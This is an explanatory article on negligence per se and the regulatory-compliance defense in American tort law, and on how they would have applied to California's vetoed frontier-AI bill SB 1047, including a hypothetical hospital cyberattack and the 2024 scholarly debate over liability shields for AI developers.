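# Negligence Per Se and the Regulatory-Compliance Defense in the Debate over AI Safety Laws

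## How safety statutes entered negligence cases before AI

Negligence per se and the regulatory-compliance defense are two rules of American tort law, the mostly judge-made law under which an injured person can sue for compensation. Both concern how a court should use a safety statute after an accident. Under negligence per se, the court treats a defendant who broke the statute without excuse as negligent, or presumes that it was. A defendant who raises the regulatory-compliance defense argues that it should escape some or all liability because it obeyed the applicable safety rules. Courts have accepted negligence per se far more readily than the compliance defense.

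Judges worked these rules out in cases about railroad crossings, unlit carriages and medicine labels. The rules now matter to AI companies because legislators have begun to write safety statutes for the most capable models, including California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes how the two rules would apply to AI developers by default, with courts often treating a violation as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence, but compliance only as evidence of care.

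### Where a statute fits in a negligence claim

Negligence means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. The plaintiff has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that there was damage to compensate.

A safety statute bears mainly on breach. In most cases, the standard of care, or the level of caution required of the defendant, is defined only as what a reasonably prudent person would have done in the same circumstances. The jury decides both what happened and what a prudent person would have done. If a statute covers the conduct, the legislature has already decided what prudence required, and the jury decides only whether the defendant broke the statute and whether the violation caused the harm.

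*Martin v. Herzog* (1920), decided by the New York Court of Appeals, is one of the best-known statements of the rule. On the night of August 21, 1915, William Martin was driving his wife in a buggy without the lights that state law required when a car hit the buggy and killed him. His widow sued the driver, Samuel Herzog, who argued that Martin himself had been negligent. The trial judge told the jurors that they could weigh the missing lights as they saw fit, and they found for the widow. The Court of Appeals held that this instruction was wrong. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that the unexcused omission of the lights was "negligence in itself", and that jurors have "no dispensing power" to relax a statutory duty. The widow lost her case, which shows that the rule binds plaintiffs as well as defendants.

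The modern wording is in section 14 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010), the American Law Institute's influential summary of the case law. A person who violates a statute without excuse is negligent if the legislature designed the statute to prevent the type of accident that occurred and to protect a class of people that includes the victim. The plaintiff must still prove causation.

The defendant must have violated a rule that applied to that defendant and that situation. CALI's *Negligence Per Se and Res Ipsa Loquitur*, a chapter of a torts casebook, reprints a 2011 New Hampshire case about a repairman, Kevin McCarthy, who fell from a ladder behind a seafood restaurant. He cited a state statute on ladder safety, but it governed only public employers. He also cited a state labor regulation, but the judge later ruled that it did not cover independent contractors like him. McCarthy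 still had an ordinary negligence claim about grease on the pavement where the ladder stood, because a plaintiff who cannot use a statute can fall back on the general standard of reasonable care.

*Gorris v. Scott*, an English case of 1874, limited claims based on a statute to the type of harm the statute was meant to prevent. A shipowner carrying sheep had ignored an order, made under the Contagious Diseases (Animals) Act 1869, to keep animals on board in pens. The sheep washed overboard, and their owner sued, arguing that pens would have saved them. He lost. In the law report published by ICLR, Chief Baron Kelly reasoned that Parliament had passed the Act "merely for sanitary purposes", to keep infected animals from passing disease to others. A second judge accepted that pens might also help prevent drowning, but Parliament had not required them for that purpose.

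Cardozo warned against confusing negligence with causation. A driver without lights owes no damages for that fault unless the lack of lights helped cause the crash. Enough street lamps might make a wagon's lights unnecessary, but Cardozo said the person who broke the law had to produce evidence of that.

Last come the excuses. Section 15 of the *Restatement (3d) on Torts* recognizes five:

- the violation was reasonable given the person's childhood, disability or physical incapacity;
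- the person took reasonable care in trying to comply;
- the person neither knew nor should have known the facts that made the statute apply;
- the public had received the requirements in a confusing form;
- compliance would have created a greater risk of physical harm than violation.

American courts apply the tests of class and harm less consistently than the Restatement's wording suggests. Geistfeld (2014), in *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes*, collects cases that depart from the tests in both directions. Many ordinances require landowners to clear snow from the sidewalk, which seems meant to protect pedestrians from slipping, yet courts often hold that the landowner owed this duty to the public at large and not to any individual. Other courts have let members of the public rely on rules that legislators wrote to protect employees, such as a requirement of safety gates on elevator shafts.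 Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, concludes that judges in these cases borrow the legislature's judgment where it answers a question the tort suit already raises, rather than carry out a legislative purpose. This is one scholar's interpretation, but it explains these cases better than the Restatement's test does.

### State variations and California's presumption

The effect of a proven violation depends on the state. Yowell (1997), in *Judicial Discretion in Adopting Legislative Standards*, found that most states treat an unexcused violation as conclusive proof of negligence. Some treat it as a rebuttable presumption, meaning the court must find negligence unless the other side proves otherwise. Others treat it only as evidence, which the jury may accept or discount. The difference matters most for a defendant who broke the law but behaved sensibly. Where a violation is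 conclusive, sensible behavior is not a defense unless it fits a recognized excuse.

A Texas case shows how negligence per se can conflict with a jury's view of reasonable care. A driver came to a red arrow, apparently the only such signal in the state's history, took it as permission to turn, and collided with a car that had a green light. The jury found her conduct reasonable. An appeals court held her negligent as a matter of law because, under a local ordinance, red meant stop. The Texas Supreme Court restored the jury's finding, but only by stretching the doctrine of excuse.

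California uses a presumption, which the legislature has written into *Evidence Code section 669*. The court presumes that a person failed to exercise due care if:

1. the person broke a public body's rule, whether a statute, an ordinance or a regulation;
2. the violation was the proximate cause of a death, a bodily injury or damage to property, meaning that the causal link was close enough for legal responsibility;
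3. the death or injury resulted from the kind of occurrence that the rule was designed to prevent; and
4. the victim belonged to the class of persons whom the rule was meant to protect.

According to the Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction, *CACI No. 418. Presumption of Negligence per se* (2025), the jury normally decides the first two points and the judge decides the last two. A defendant can therefore defeat the presumption before the jury considers it by persuading the judge that the legislature meant to prevent a different danger or protect a different group of people.

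An adult defendant can rebut the presumption by proving that he did what a person of ordinary prudence "who desired to comply with the law" would have done. The quoted words narrow the defense to one that covers someone who tried to obey and failed for reasons outside his control, but does not clearly cover someone who thought the rule pointless and took different precautions. A companion instruction, *CACI No. 420. Negligence per se* (2025), lists the excuses a jury may consider: incapacity, inability to obey despite reasonable care, an emergency that the person did not cause, and a greater risk of harm from obeying. Children have a separate rebuttal, unless they were doing something that normally only adults do.

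### Why the statute need not give anyone a right to sue

Some statutes contain a private right of action, which lets individuals sue over a violation. Many safety laws provide only for fines or criminal penalties, but they can still set the standard of care because the plaintiff in a negligence per se case brings an ordinary common-law negligence suit, not a suit under the statute. She uses the statute to prove one part of her claim. California courts therefore describe negligence per se as an evidentiary presumption within a negligence claim rather than a separate cause of action.

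Justice Roger Traynor explained how safety statutes enter negligence cases in *Clinkscales v. Carver* (1943), in a passage that California courts still quote. A legislature's standard determines civil liability, he wrote, "only because the court accepts it." Courts have several reasons to accept it. It would be awkward for a judge to let a jury find conduct reasonable when the legislature has made it unlawful. The legislature also speaks for the community with more authority than twelve jurors do. And a fixed standard spares the parties the cost and unpredictability of arguing the same point in every trial.

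Critics of the doctrine, whose case Yowell summarizes, reply that legislators who set a small fine have not considered whether the same conduct should lead to ruinous damages. Their point is strongest for statutes that impose strict liability, meaning liability even when the defendant took all reasonable care. If courts borrow such a statute without allowing excuses, negligence liability no longer depends on fault.

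Courts choose whether to borrow a statute as the standard of care, so they can also decline to. The American Law Institute's earlier summary, the Restatement (Second), gives the example of a six-mile-per-hour speed limit that nobody has repealed. Courts can also look beyond their own state's statutes. California judges, for example, may adopt a federal statute or regulation as the standard of care. But if a legislature expressly states how its statute should affect tort claims, courts must follow that provision.

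The problem is harder when a statute requires something that the common law never did. Drivers, for instance, had no general common-law duty to stop and help a stranger, so a statute requiring them to do so raises the question of duty as well as breach. Yowell argues that a court should then decide openly whether to change the law of duty. The California Supreme Court did something close to this in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), when it recognized a new duty of psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. The court relied on a legislative compromise already in the state's rules of evidence, which lifted the confidentiality of therapy where disclosure was necessary to prevent danger.

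### Why obeying the statute counts for less

In *Grand Trunk Railway v. Ives* (1892), a railroad argued that it had taken every precaution the law required at a crossing. The U.S. Supreme Court did not accept this as a complete defense. It reasoned that neither legislators nor railroad commissioners could decide in advance what care every crossing would need in every case.

Most states still follow the rule in section 288C of the Restatement (Second), which lets a jury find a defendant negligent despite compliance with a safety statute if a reasonable person would have taken additional precautions. Under section 4 of the Restatement (Third) on products liability, a product that violates a safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risks that the rule addresses. The court properly considers compliance too, but it does not rule out a finding of defect.

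The usual explanation for the difference is that safety statutes set minimums. Falling below the minimum is careless, while reaching it leaves open whether the situation called for more. Geistfeld makes the point exact with the test that courts use for product designs. A precaution is necessary if its burden, B, is less than the expected harm it would prevent, PL (the probability of the harm times its size):

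B < PL

Suppose a product can cause fires and electric shocks, with expected harm of 100 dollars per unit from fire (PL₁) and 90 from shock (PL₂). The regulator considers only fire and requires a part that costs 60 and removes that risk. A different design would remove both risks for 120. It fails the test if fire is the only danger, since 120 is more than 100. Tort law counts both dangers, which together come to 190, so a reasonable manufacturer would choose the safer design:

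B < PL₁ + PL₂

A jury that holds the compliant manufacturer liable does not contradict the regulator, who never considered shocks.

The result changes if the regulator did consider both risks and rejected the safer design because it cost 250 at the time. A plaintiff who says the manufacturer should have used that design is asking the jury to reverse the regulator's decision on the same facts. Geistfeld argues that compliance should then be a complete defense. The defense lapses if the price of the design later falls to 120, if someone invents a cheaper precaution, or if a new danger comes to light. Where costs and knowledge change quickly, this defense would not last long unless regulators revised the rules often.

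Under the Restatement, a court "may" treat compliance with a safety standard as conclusive when the standard is recent, addresses the very issue in the case, and came out of a full, fair and thorough process that drew on real expertise. Geistfeld goes further and would have courts defer whenever the regulator had actually settled the question.

Both positions leave most defendants without a complete defense, and some lawyers have long thought this wrong. A 1991 study for the American Law Institute recommended wider recognition of the defense on the grounds that regulators have specialized knowledge and see a whole industry, while a jury sees one injured person, and that liability on top of regulation may discourage valuable activities. Geistfeld replies that the defendant should have to prove that the regulator dealt with the whole problem, because regulators seldom do. His example is the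 Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which is often cited as the best case for the defense. The FDA oversees about a trillion dollars' worth of products a year and has itself admitted to "serious scientific deficiencies". Geistfeld's argument justifies putting the burden of proof on the defendant, but it does not show that any particular regulation is incomplete.

### Drugs, devices and preemption

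Compliance did decide a case in the Supreme Court of California, *Ramirez v. Plough, Inc.* (1993). In March 1986 a mother gave her son, who was less than four months old, St. Joseph Aspirin for Children for what looked like a cold. He developed Reye's syndrome, a rare disease that studies had linked to aspirin, and suffered severe brain damage. The package carried a warning about the syndrome in English, but the mother read only Spanish. There was evidence that the manufacturer, Plough, had advertised the aspirin in Spanish in Los Angeles and New York. An intermediate court thought a jury should decide whether a reasonable company would have printed the warning in Spanish too.

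The Supreme Court disagreed. It began from the ordinary rule that compliance is only a minimum, then examined the regulations. FDA rules prescribed the subjects of the warnings and much of their wording. They required English and encouraged labeling in other languages, but made it mandatory only in places such as Puerto Rico. California law also required only English, although the legislature had ordered translations in dozens of other settings, from ballots to mortgage notices. The court inferred that the FDA and the legislature had deliberately left foreign-language warnings optional. It added that courts were poorly equipped to weigh label space, translation costs and the needs of a country with more than 148 languages, and it adopted the regulatory standard as the tort standard.

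The holding is narrow. Plough's compliance settled the question of language, but the court left open a suit over misleading advertising in a foreign language. The plaintiff also argued that Plough should have withdrawn the aspirin altogether, and on that question the judges said that the FDA's view deserved serious consideration but did not bind them.

Michigan's legislature went much further in 1995. Under its product-liability statute, a drug was not legally defective if the FDA had approved it and the drug and its labeling complied with the approval. Manufacturers who had deceived the agency or bribed its officials could lose the protection. The rule covered nearly any claim that an approved drug was unsafe, whereas *Ramirez* concerned one question about one kind of label. The Michigan rule was a liability shield, a statutory provision that bars suits, often only if the defendant met stated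 requirements. Michigan repealed it in 2023.

Michigan could do so because the shield was a matter of state law. A state has no such power over preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, including tort law. A compliance defense, whether it comes from a court or a state legislature, concerns what state tort law requires of the defendant, while preemption concerns whether federal law allows the state to require it at all. If federal law does not allow it, the claim fails however careless the defendant was.

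Two U.S. Supreme Court decisions show that whether FDA approval of a product bars an injury suit depends largely on what Congress wrote. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued over a balloon catheter that had ruptured during surgery. The FDA had approved the device before its sale, and the federal statute on medical devices expressly forbids states to add safety requirements of their own. The Court held that this clause barred the suit. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician had lost part of her arm after an injection of Wyeth's anti-nausea drug, whose label the FDA had approved. Congress had enacted no comparable clause for prescription drugs, and Wyeth could have strengthened its warning without waiting for the agency's permission, so the Court upheld her verdict.

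Federal law can preempt state claims without an express clause. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), one of the decisions Geistfeld lists, the Court held that federal law implicitly bars states from requiring makers of generic drugs to change their labels. Geistfeld thinks courts would seldom need implied preemption if they took the compliance defense seriously, because a regulator's considered decision would defeat the same claims under state law. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), by contrast, a federal rule let carmakers choose between two types of seatbelt, and the Court held that the rule did not bar a claim that Mazda's choice, though lawful, made the car defective.

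## How SB 1047 would have affected injury lawsuits

SB 1047 would have set safety rules for the most expensive AI models without giving injured people a right to sue under it. They could still have cited it in an ordinary negligence suit and asked the judge to apply the presumption in Evidence Code section 669. How much that would have helped them depended on wording that the legislature rewrote several times in 2024.

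### The early drafts

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), in the California Legislature on February 7, 2024. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists twelve versions between then and September.

The early versions of SB 1047 required developers to consider, before training a model, whether they could rule out certain hazardous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or do $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Developers that could not rule them out had to take several precautions, including to "implement all covered guidance". Covered guidance included industry best practices and publications by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and by a new state office called the Frontier Model Division.

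In ordinary negligence law, a jury may, but need not, count a defendant's failure to follow industry best practices against it. Under the early drafts of SB 1047, that failure would have violated the statute, and a plaintiff could have argued that the court must presume negligence. Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody knew which practices would qualify. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis of the March 20 draft, partly supported this objection. Reasonableness is a common standard in tort law, according to the analysis, but it appeared in so many of the bill's definitions that the bill was hard to interpret.

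The March draft also treated some mistakes as compliance. A developer that wrongly concluded in good faith that its model had no hazardous capability still complied with that part of the law if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. Because the mistaken conclusion would not have been a violation, a plaintiff could not have used it to invoke a presumption of negligence. The protection did not cover unreasonable conclusions, such as one that overlooked a risk another developer had already found in a comparable model. Plaintiffs could still have sued for ordinary negligence, because the March draft expressly preserved rights and remedies under existing law. The February version did not expressly preserve remedies.

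Under the April 8 text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the Frontier Model Division would have had to propose model jury instructions for suits by "individuals injured by a hazardous capability of a covered model". The division was to consider five factors. Three concerned the developer's safety and security protocol, its written plan for managing severe risks: how rigorous it was, how it compared with other developers' protocols, and how good its tests and safeguards were. Another was whether the developer had followed the protocol and whether doing so "might plausibly have avoided causing a particular harm". The last was how carefully the developer had investigated its model's risks.

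In June, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024) described a bill that still included jury instructions. The bill now required a developer's safety protocol to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

### Anthropic and the August amendments

On July 23, Anthropic (2024), which develops the Claude models, wrote to the Assembly that it would support the bill only if legislators amended it. It mainly objected to what it called pre-harm enforcement, which would let the state sue over an inadequate protocol before anyone had been hurt. The company argued that safety practice was too immature for a state office to prescribe. Anthropic's own policy was less than a year old, and applying it to a first product launch had exposed many ambiguities.

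Anthropic proposed that each developer write and publish its own protocol, and that the state mainly police whether the developer was honest about it. If a catastrophe followed, the quality of the protocol would be a factor in deciding whether the developer had taken "reasonable care". In its letter, Anthropic described the bill as mostly a way to strengthen and clarify existing tort law. It argued that a laptop maker cannot realistically stop a terrorist from using its machine to plan an attack, but an AI developer can train a model not to help, and therefore has a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it.

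*Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that any scheme of liability after the fact gives a developer too little reason to prevent a catastrophe, because a company worth $5 billion cannot pay for $400 billion in damage. The post favored penalties for creating the risk, as with nuclear plants.

Legislators amended the bill on August 19 and again on August 22. THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported that they had replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", abolished the Frontier Model Division and removed the criminal penalties for perjury. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* credited Anthropic with contributing to the changes. In its July letter, Anthropic had asked legislators to abolish the division and remove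 the perjury penalties. Legislators turned down other requests, keeping the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, which Anthropic wanted to extend to 15 days, and the identity checks on customers of large computing clusters. In an August 21 letter to Governor Newsom, Anthropic (2024) described the new text as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and judged that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

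The final bill dropped the jury instructions and the Frontier Model Division but kept the content of the instructions. It listed four factors for judging reasonable care, all of which closely resemble items on the February list. Anthropic had asked for one of them, the quality of the protocol, to go into the statute itself. Legislators most likely accepted this idea and carried it out with language they already had.

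### What the enrolled bill provided

The Assembly passed the final text on August 28 and the Senate on August 29. The enrolled bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train, and some costly modifications of them. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from certain crimes committed by a model with little human oversight; and other comparably serious harms.

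Section 22603 contained the developer's duties. The ones most likely to matter in an injury suit were these:

- write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy, and ensure that staff implement it "as written";
- assess before release whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests;
- take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place;
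- withhold the model if it poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm;
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026; and
- report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours.

The bill no longer required developers to implement outside guidance, only to "consider" it, so a plaintiff could not have treated every neglected best practice as a violation.

The Attorney General would have enforced these duties. If a violation caused death, bodily harm or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, a court could have imposed a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the limits would have been $10 million and $30 million. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supported the bill, noted in its *SB 1047 Media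 Advisory* (2024) that a court could also have ordered a developer to fix a dangerous flaw before any harm occurred. Penalties would have gone into a state fund for law enforcement. The Attorney General could also have sought monetary damages, but the final text omitted an earlier phrase directing them to "persons aggrieved".

Section 22606(b) set out the four factors for deciding whether a developer had exercised the reasonable care that section 22603 required:

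1. the quality of its protocol;
2. how faithfully it implemented and followed the protocol;
3. whether the protocol was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of comparably powerful models; and
4. the rigor with which it investigated, documented and managed the risk of critical harm.

SB 1047 listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, and it called all four "relevant but not conclusive". The bill would also have voided contract terms that waived liability for a violation or shifted it to someone else in exchange for use of the developer's products. A hospital that licensed a model could therefore have ignored a term making it pay for the developer's violations.

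SB 1047's developer provisions mention neither negligence per se nor a regulatory-compliance defense. The word "negligence" appears in them only once, in a reference to crimes that require gross negligence. Under section 22606(e), the enforcement section did not limit the application of other laws, which include Evidence Code section 669, California's negligence per se statute. Section 22608 made the new duties cumulative with existing ones, relieved nobody of duties under other law, and preserved existing rights and remedies. Together, these two clauses would have left an injured person free to use the statute in a negligence suit and given a developer no immunity for obeying it.

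### A skipped test and an attack on a hospital

No court ever applied SB 1047, so what follows is inference from its text and from section 669.

Suppose a developer's protocol promises that, before release, specialists will test whether a model can break into hospital networks. The launch is running late, so the company skips the test. An attacker then uses the model to plan and carry out an intrusion into a large hospital group's network. Doctors lose access to medical records for two days, a patient dies after receiving a drug she was allergic to, and her family sues the developer for negligence.

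The family's strongest argument is that the developer violated SB 1047. The developer had to implement its protocol as written, and the protocol had to be specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed it. A skipped test should be obvious from the records. The developer might reply that the duty to implement the protocol appears in a list of things to do before training begins, and this test came later. That reading would remove most of what the duty requires. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which supporters of the bill appear to have written, treated the list as also applying during training. The family could also cite the separate duty to assess the model before release.

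The developer could better reply that the legislature made following the protocol "not conclusive" on the question of reasonable care, so a court should not treat one skipped test as negligence in itself. This argument might succeed in a state where a violation is conclusive proof of negligence. California's rebuttable presumption is compatible with both provisions, because a court would presume negligence from the skipped test and then consider the developer's excuse, though a late launch would be a weak one.

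The judge would next decide whether the statute protected people like the patient. The enrolled bill referred to threats to public safety and defined critical infrastructure by its importance to, among other things, public health. A hospital patient easily fits that description. The developer could compare the bill to the snow-clearing ordinances that courts read as creating a duty only to the public at large, especially since the Attorney General would have enforced it. The penalty clause weakens that comparison because it covered violations that cause "death or bodily harm to another human".

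The type of harm is more doubtful. Legislators wrote the duties to prevent mass casualties or $500 million of damage, and one death in one hospital is neither, so the developer could rely on *Gorris v. Scott*, the case of the sheep washed overboard. The family would answer that a cyberattack on critical infrastructure is the kind of event the legislature had in mind, and that the threshold concerns its size. If the attack disabled hospitals across the state and caused $500 million of damage, the family should win this point. If it affected one hospital for two days, a judge could reasonably decide for either side. The definition of critical harm also required the model to conduct the attack or give precise instructions for it, and excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. A family whose attacker had used the model only to polish a deceptive email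 would probably fail to meet this definition.

Causation may be the hardest part to prove. The family would have to show that the test would probably have revealed the danger, that the developer would then have added safeguards or delayed the release, and that this would have stopped the attacker. Experts could dispute each step. A skilled attacker might have succeeded with a rival's model or with no model, and the bill's supporters wrote in their summary that judges would ask about this. The family would also have to prove that the patient would have lived if the records had been available. The attacker's intervening crime would be less of an obstacle, because misuse by outsiders was one of the main dangers the statute addressed and the developer could hardly call it unforeseeable.

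If the judge rejected the presumption because of the type of harm, the family could still argue ordinary negligence under Civil Code section 1714(a), which the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis listed as existing law. The skipped test would still be useful evidence, because the developer itself had identified it as a sensible precaution. But the jury would decide for itself whether skipping the test was careless.

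### Specific duties and the duty of reasonable care

The family has a fairly strong case over the skipped test because the developer broke a specific promise. If the developer had instead run every test in the protocol, but the family thought its safeguards were too weak, they could allege that it violated the duty to take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards. To prove that violation, they would have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which is what the presumption is supposed to spare them from proving. The statute would give the jury no more specific a standard than negligence law already does. The same is true of the ban on releasing a model that poses an "unreasonable risk".

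The August amendments probably made negligence per se even less useful to plaintiffs. Under the earlier wording, a protocol had to provide reasonable assurance of a result, so even a diligent developer might have broken the law if its protocol fell short. A plaintiff could have tried to prove that violation without proving carelessness. The amended bill required reasonable care instead, so a plaintiff would have had to prove nearly the same thing under the statute as under common law.

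The four factors would have helped a little. They listed what the court was to examine, and the comparison with other developers would have given the family's lawyers a reason to show the jury rival companies' protocols. The bill would also have made it harder for a developer to argue that it had no responsibility for what strangers did with its model. Both sides in the August negotiations seem to have understood the bill this way. Its supporters wrote in their summary that developers were already liable for failing to take reasonable care and that SB 1047 provided "more clarity than existing tort law", while Anthropic praised it for clarifying the standard of care.

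Specific duties have a different weakness, because breaking them often injures nobody. A developer that reports a stolen model after five days instead of three has violated the 72-hour rule. But the report goes to the Attorney General, and the reporting provision did not require anyone to warn hospitals. The family would have to show that a prompt report would have led someone to prevent the attack. A missing audit raises a similar problem. An auditor might have noticed the skipped test, but, as Anthropic observed in August, developers did not have to adopt an auditor's recommendations.

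The duty to follow the protocol would have been the most useful one for a plaintiff because it was specific and closely connected to the injury. But the developer would have written the protocol, so a company worried about lawsuits could have promised fewer tests to reduce its risk of breaking a promise. The bill limited this tactic by requiring detailed testing procedures and by making an inferior protocol evidence of carelessness. A plaintiff who claimed that a protocol promised too little would still have had to argue about what reasonable care required.

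### The same attack with a compliant developer

A developer could run the hospital test, find no serious danger, publish its protocol, pass its audit and meet every deadline. An attacker could still get around the safeguards with a technique the testers had not tried, and the patient would die as before.

Although the family could not have cited a specific violation, the developer's compliance would not have been a complete defense. Section 22608 would have preserved the ordinary rule that compliance is only a minimum. Under the "not conclusive" language, following a good protocol would have been strong evidence of care, but the jury could still have found the developer negligent. To prove full compliance, the developer would first have had to persuade the jury that it had taken reasonable care, because the statute required reasonable care.

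A judge probably could not have gone further and accepted compliance as settling the matter, as the California Supreme Court did with the aspirin label in *Ramirez v. Plough*. In that case, the FDA and the legislature had already dealt with the disputed question. Under SB 1047, no agency would have approved the developer's tests or decided which ones were sufficient, and the state's guidance on protocols would not have been binding. The bill also required each developer to give the Attorney General an annual assessment of the risk that following its protocol "may be insufficient" to prevent critical harm. If the family's lawyers had obtained the assessment, they could have used it to show that the company knew its precautions might fall short.

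In practice, a compliant developer would still have been in a much better position than one that skipped the test. It could have shown the jury its test results, its auditor's report and a protocol at least as good as its competitors'. It might well have won, but it would have had to do so at trial or by showing before trial that the family lacked evidence of carelessness or causation.

### The veto

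Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. In his veto message, he objected mainly that the bill covered models based on their cost and computing power instead of the risks of their actual use. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, and that a law confined to the largest ones could give the public a false sense of security. He agreed that developers should adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face severe, enforceable consequences. He did not rely on opponents' complaint that the bill created new civil liability, and he did not discuss negligence suits or whether compliance should protect a developer from them.

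## The argument over protecting developers who comply

While SB 1047 was still before the legislature, legal scholars began to debate how much protection from liability a developer should get for obeying a safety statute. In May 2024, *Lawfare*, an online publication on law and national security, published two articles relevant to the question. Neither favored full protection, but they disagreed about almost everything else.

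### Two proposals from May 2024

Van der Merwe and colleagues defended the ordinary rule that a violation counts for more than compliance. Under that rule, a developer that skips a required test risks paying damages on top of any fine. They thought the threat of damages most useful where regulators would struggle to notice the missing test.

Van der Merwe and colleagues were wary of liability shields that depend on compliance. They argued that a shielded company has less reason to do anything the rules do not require, and that the industry's safety practices could "ossify" while people still understand little about AI safety. A court judges each accident after it happens, so it can fault a developer for ignoring a precaution that became standard after the legislature last acted. Companies may also find it harder to influence courts in fifty states than to lobby one agency. The researchers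 thought conditional shields might be one way to balance safety and innovation, but they opposed anything as broad as Section 230, the 1996 federal provision that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

Gabriel Weil, who teaches torts at Touro Law, argued in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (2024) that the bill tied liability too closely to a list of precautions. He reasoned that because nobody knows how to make frontier AI safe, a developer could take every precaution on the list and still release a dangerous model. It would also be extremely hard to prove that a safety plan had failed to give "reasonable assurance" if nobody had yet thought of a better plan. Weil wanted developers to ask what would make their systems safe rather than which precautions would keep the Attorney General from proving a violation.

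The list mattered somewhat less than Weil suggested, because the bill left ordinary negligence suits in place. But a plaintiff in such a suit would usually face the same difficulty, because she also has to identify something a reasonable developer would have done differently.

Weil's remedy was to make developers strictly liable, however careful they had been. Courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting and hazardous waste disposal. Under the Restatement (Third), such an activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Weil argued that building a model with more than 10^26 computing operations meets both conditions if the model could plausibly cause more than $500 million of damage.

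He added two measures for disasters whose damages no company could pay. Developers would have to buy liability insurance, with more coverage for more hazardous models, so that a cautious insurer would have a say before release. Courts would also award punitive damages when a model caused a limited harm that showed a catastrophe had been likely. They would base the award on the catastrophe the developer had risked, even if the award came to many times the victims' losses.

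Under Weil's scheme, negligence per se and the compliance defense would both lose most of their importance, because a plaintiff would not need to prove a violation to establish liability and a developer could not escape liability by showing that it complied.

### The case for protection

A developer chooses its precautions before release, but a jury judges them years later, after an injury. Under the ordinary rule, a developer can meet every requirement and still not know whether it has done enough. Courts would answer that question slowly because, as van der Merwe and colleagues acknowledged, a tort case can take years or even decades, and most viable claims settle before judgment. If compliance protected developers, they could read the statute, work out the cost of complying and plan accordingly.

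Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, made a related complaint in AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025). Phrases such as "reasonable protections" and "unreasonable risk" leave developers guessing, he wrote, and nobody agrees on who should define them. More than 1,000 AI bills were under consideration nationwide, most of them in the states. Large companies have compliance departments to follow such laws, but small ones may not be able to afford one. Frazier wanted Congress to prevent fifty different regimes. That remedy differs from a compliance defense in state law, but both respond to the complaint that developers cannot tell in advance what the law expects of them.

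Frazier also doubted that judges have the technical knowledge to make decisions that could shape how companies build AI, and the same doubt applies to jurors. Courts normally rely on expert witnesses, but van der Merwe and colleagues pointed out that many leading researchers have close professional and social ties to the developers. A specialist agency might well judge a safety test better than a jury could. That is a good reason to defer to rules written by such an agency, but a weaker reason to defer to a statute like SB 1047, which would have left each developer to write its own protocol.

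Liability on top of regulation can also make a developer pay twice for the same risk, first for the precautions the state requires and then in damages when those precautions fail. Van der Merwe and colleagues replied that the ordinary rule already reduces this burden, because a compliant developer can use its compliance as evidence that it was careful.

A demanding liability rule could also hurt the public by leading developers to withhold models that would do more good than harm. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help hospitals repair their networks, but it can also help criminals attack them. The developer would have to pay for the attacks while earning only part of the benefit of the repairs. Weil answered that if AI is as valuable as its supporters expect, developers will still profit after paying for the damage. That is true only if they can collect enough of the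 value from their customers, and a developer that gives its model away collects very little.

Dean Ball, who writes the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, observed that COVID vaccines, rocket launches, cell towers and social media all came with some limit on tort liability. Software companies have mostly avoided liability through contracts in which customers accept the product as is. Ball doubted that AI companies could rely on such contracts for long, because judges can extend liability without new legislation. He therefore thought defending the status quo was the industry's riskiest strategy, and he looked for something developers could offer in return for protection.

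One possibility was a central regulator, public or private, whose rules developers would accept in exchange for complete immunity or firm limits on liability. Another was immunity for companies that met industry best practices. This would be less likely to stop safety methods from changing, because a startup with a better idea could ignore those practices and rely on its insurance. Ball saw weaknesses in both plans, because central regulators come under political pressure and courts have tended to weaken limits on liability over time.

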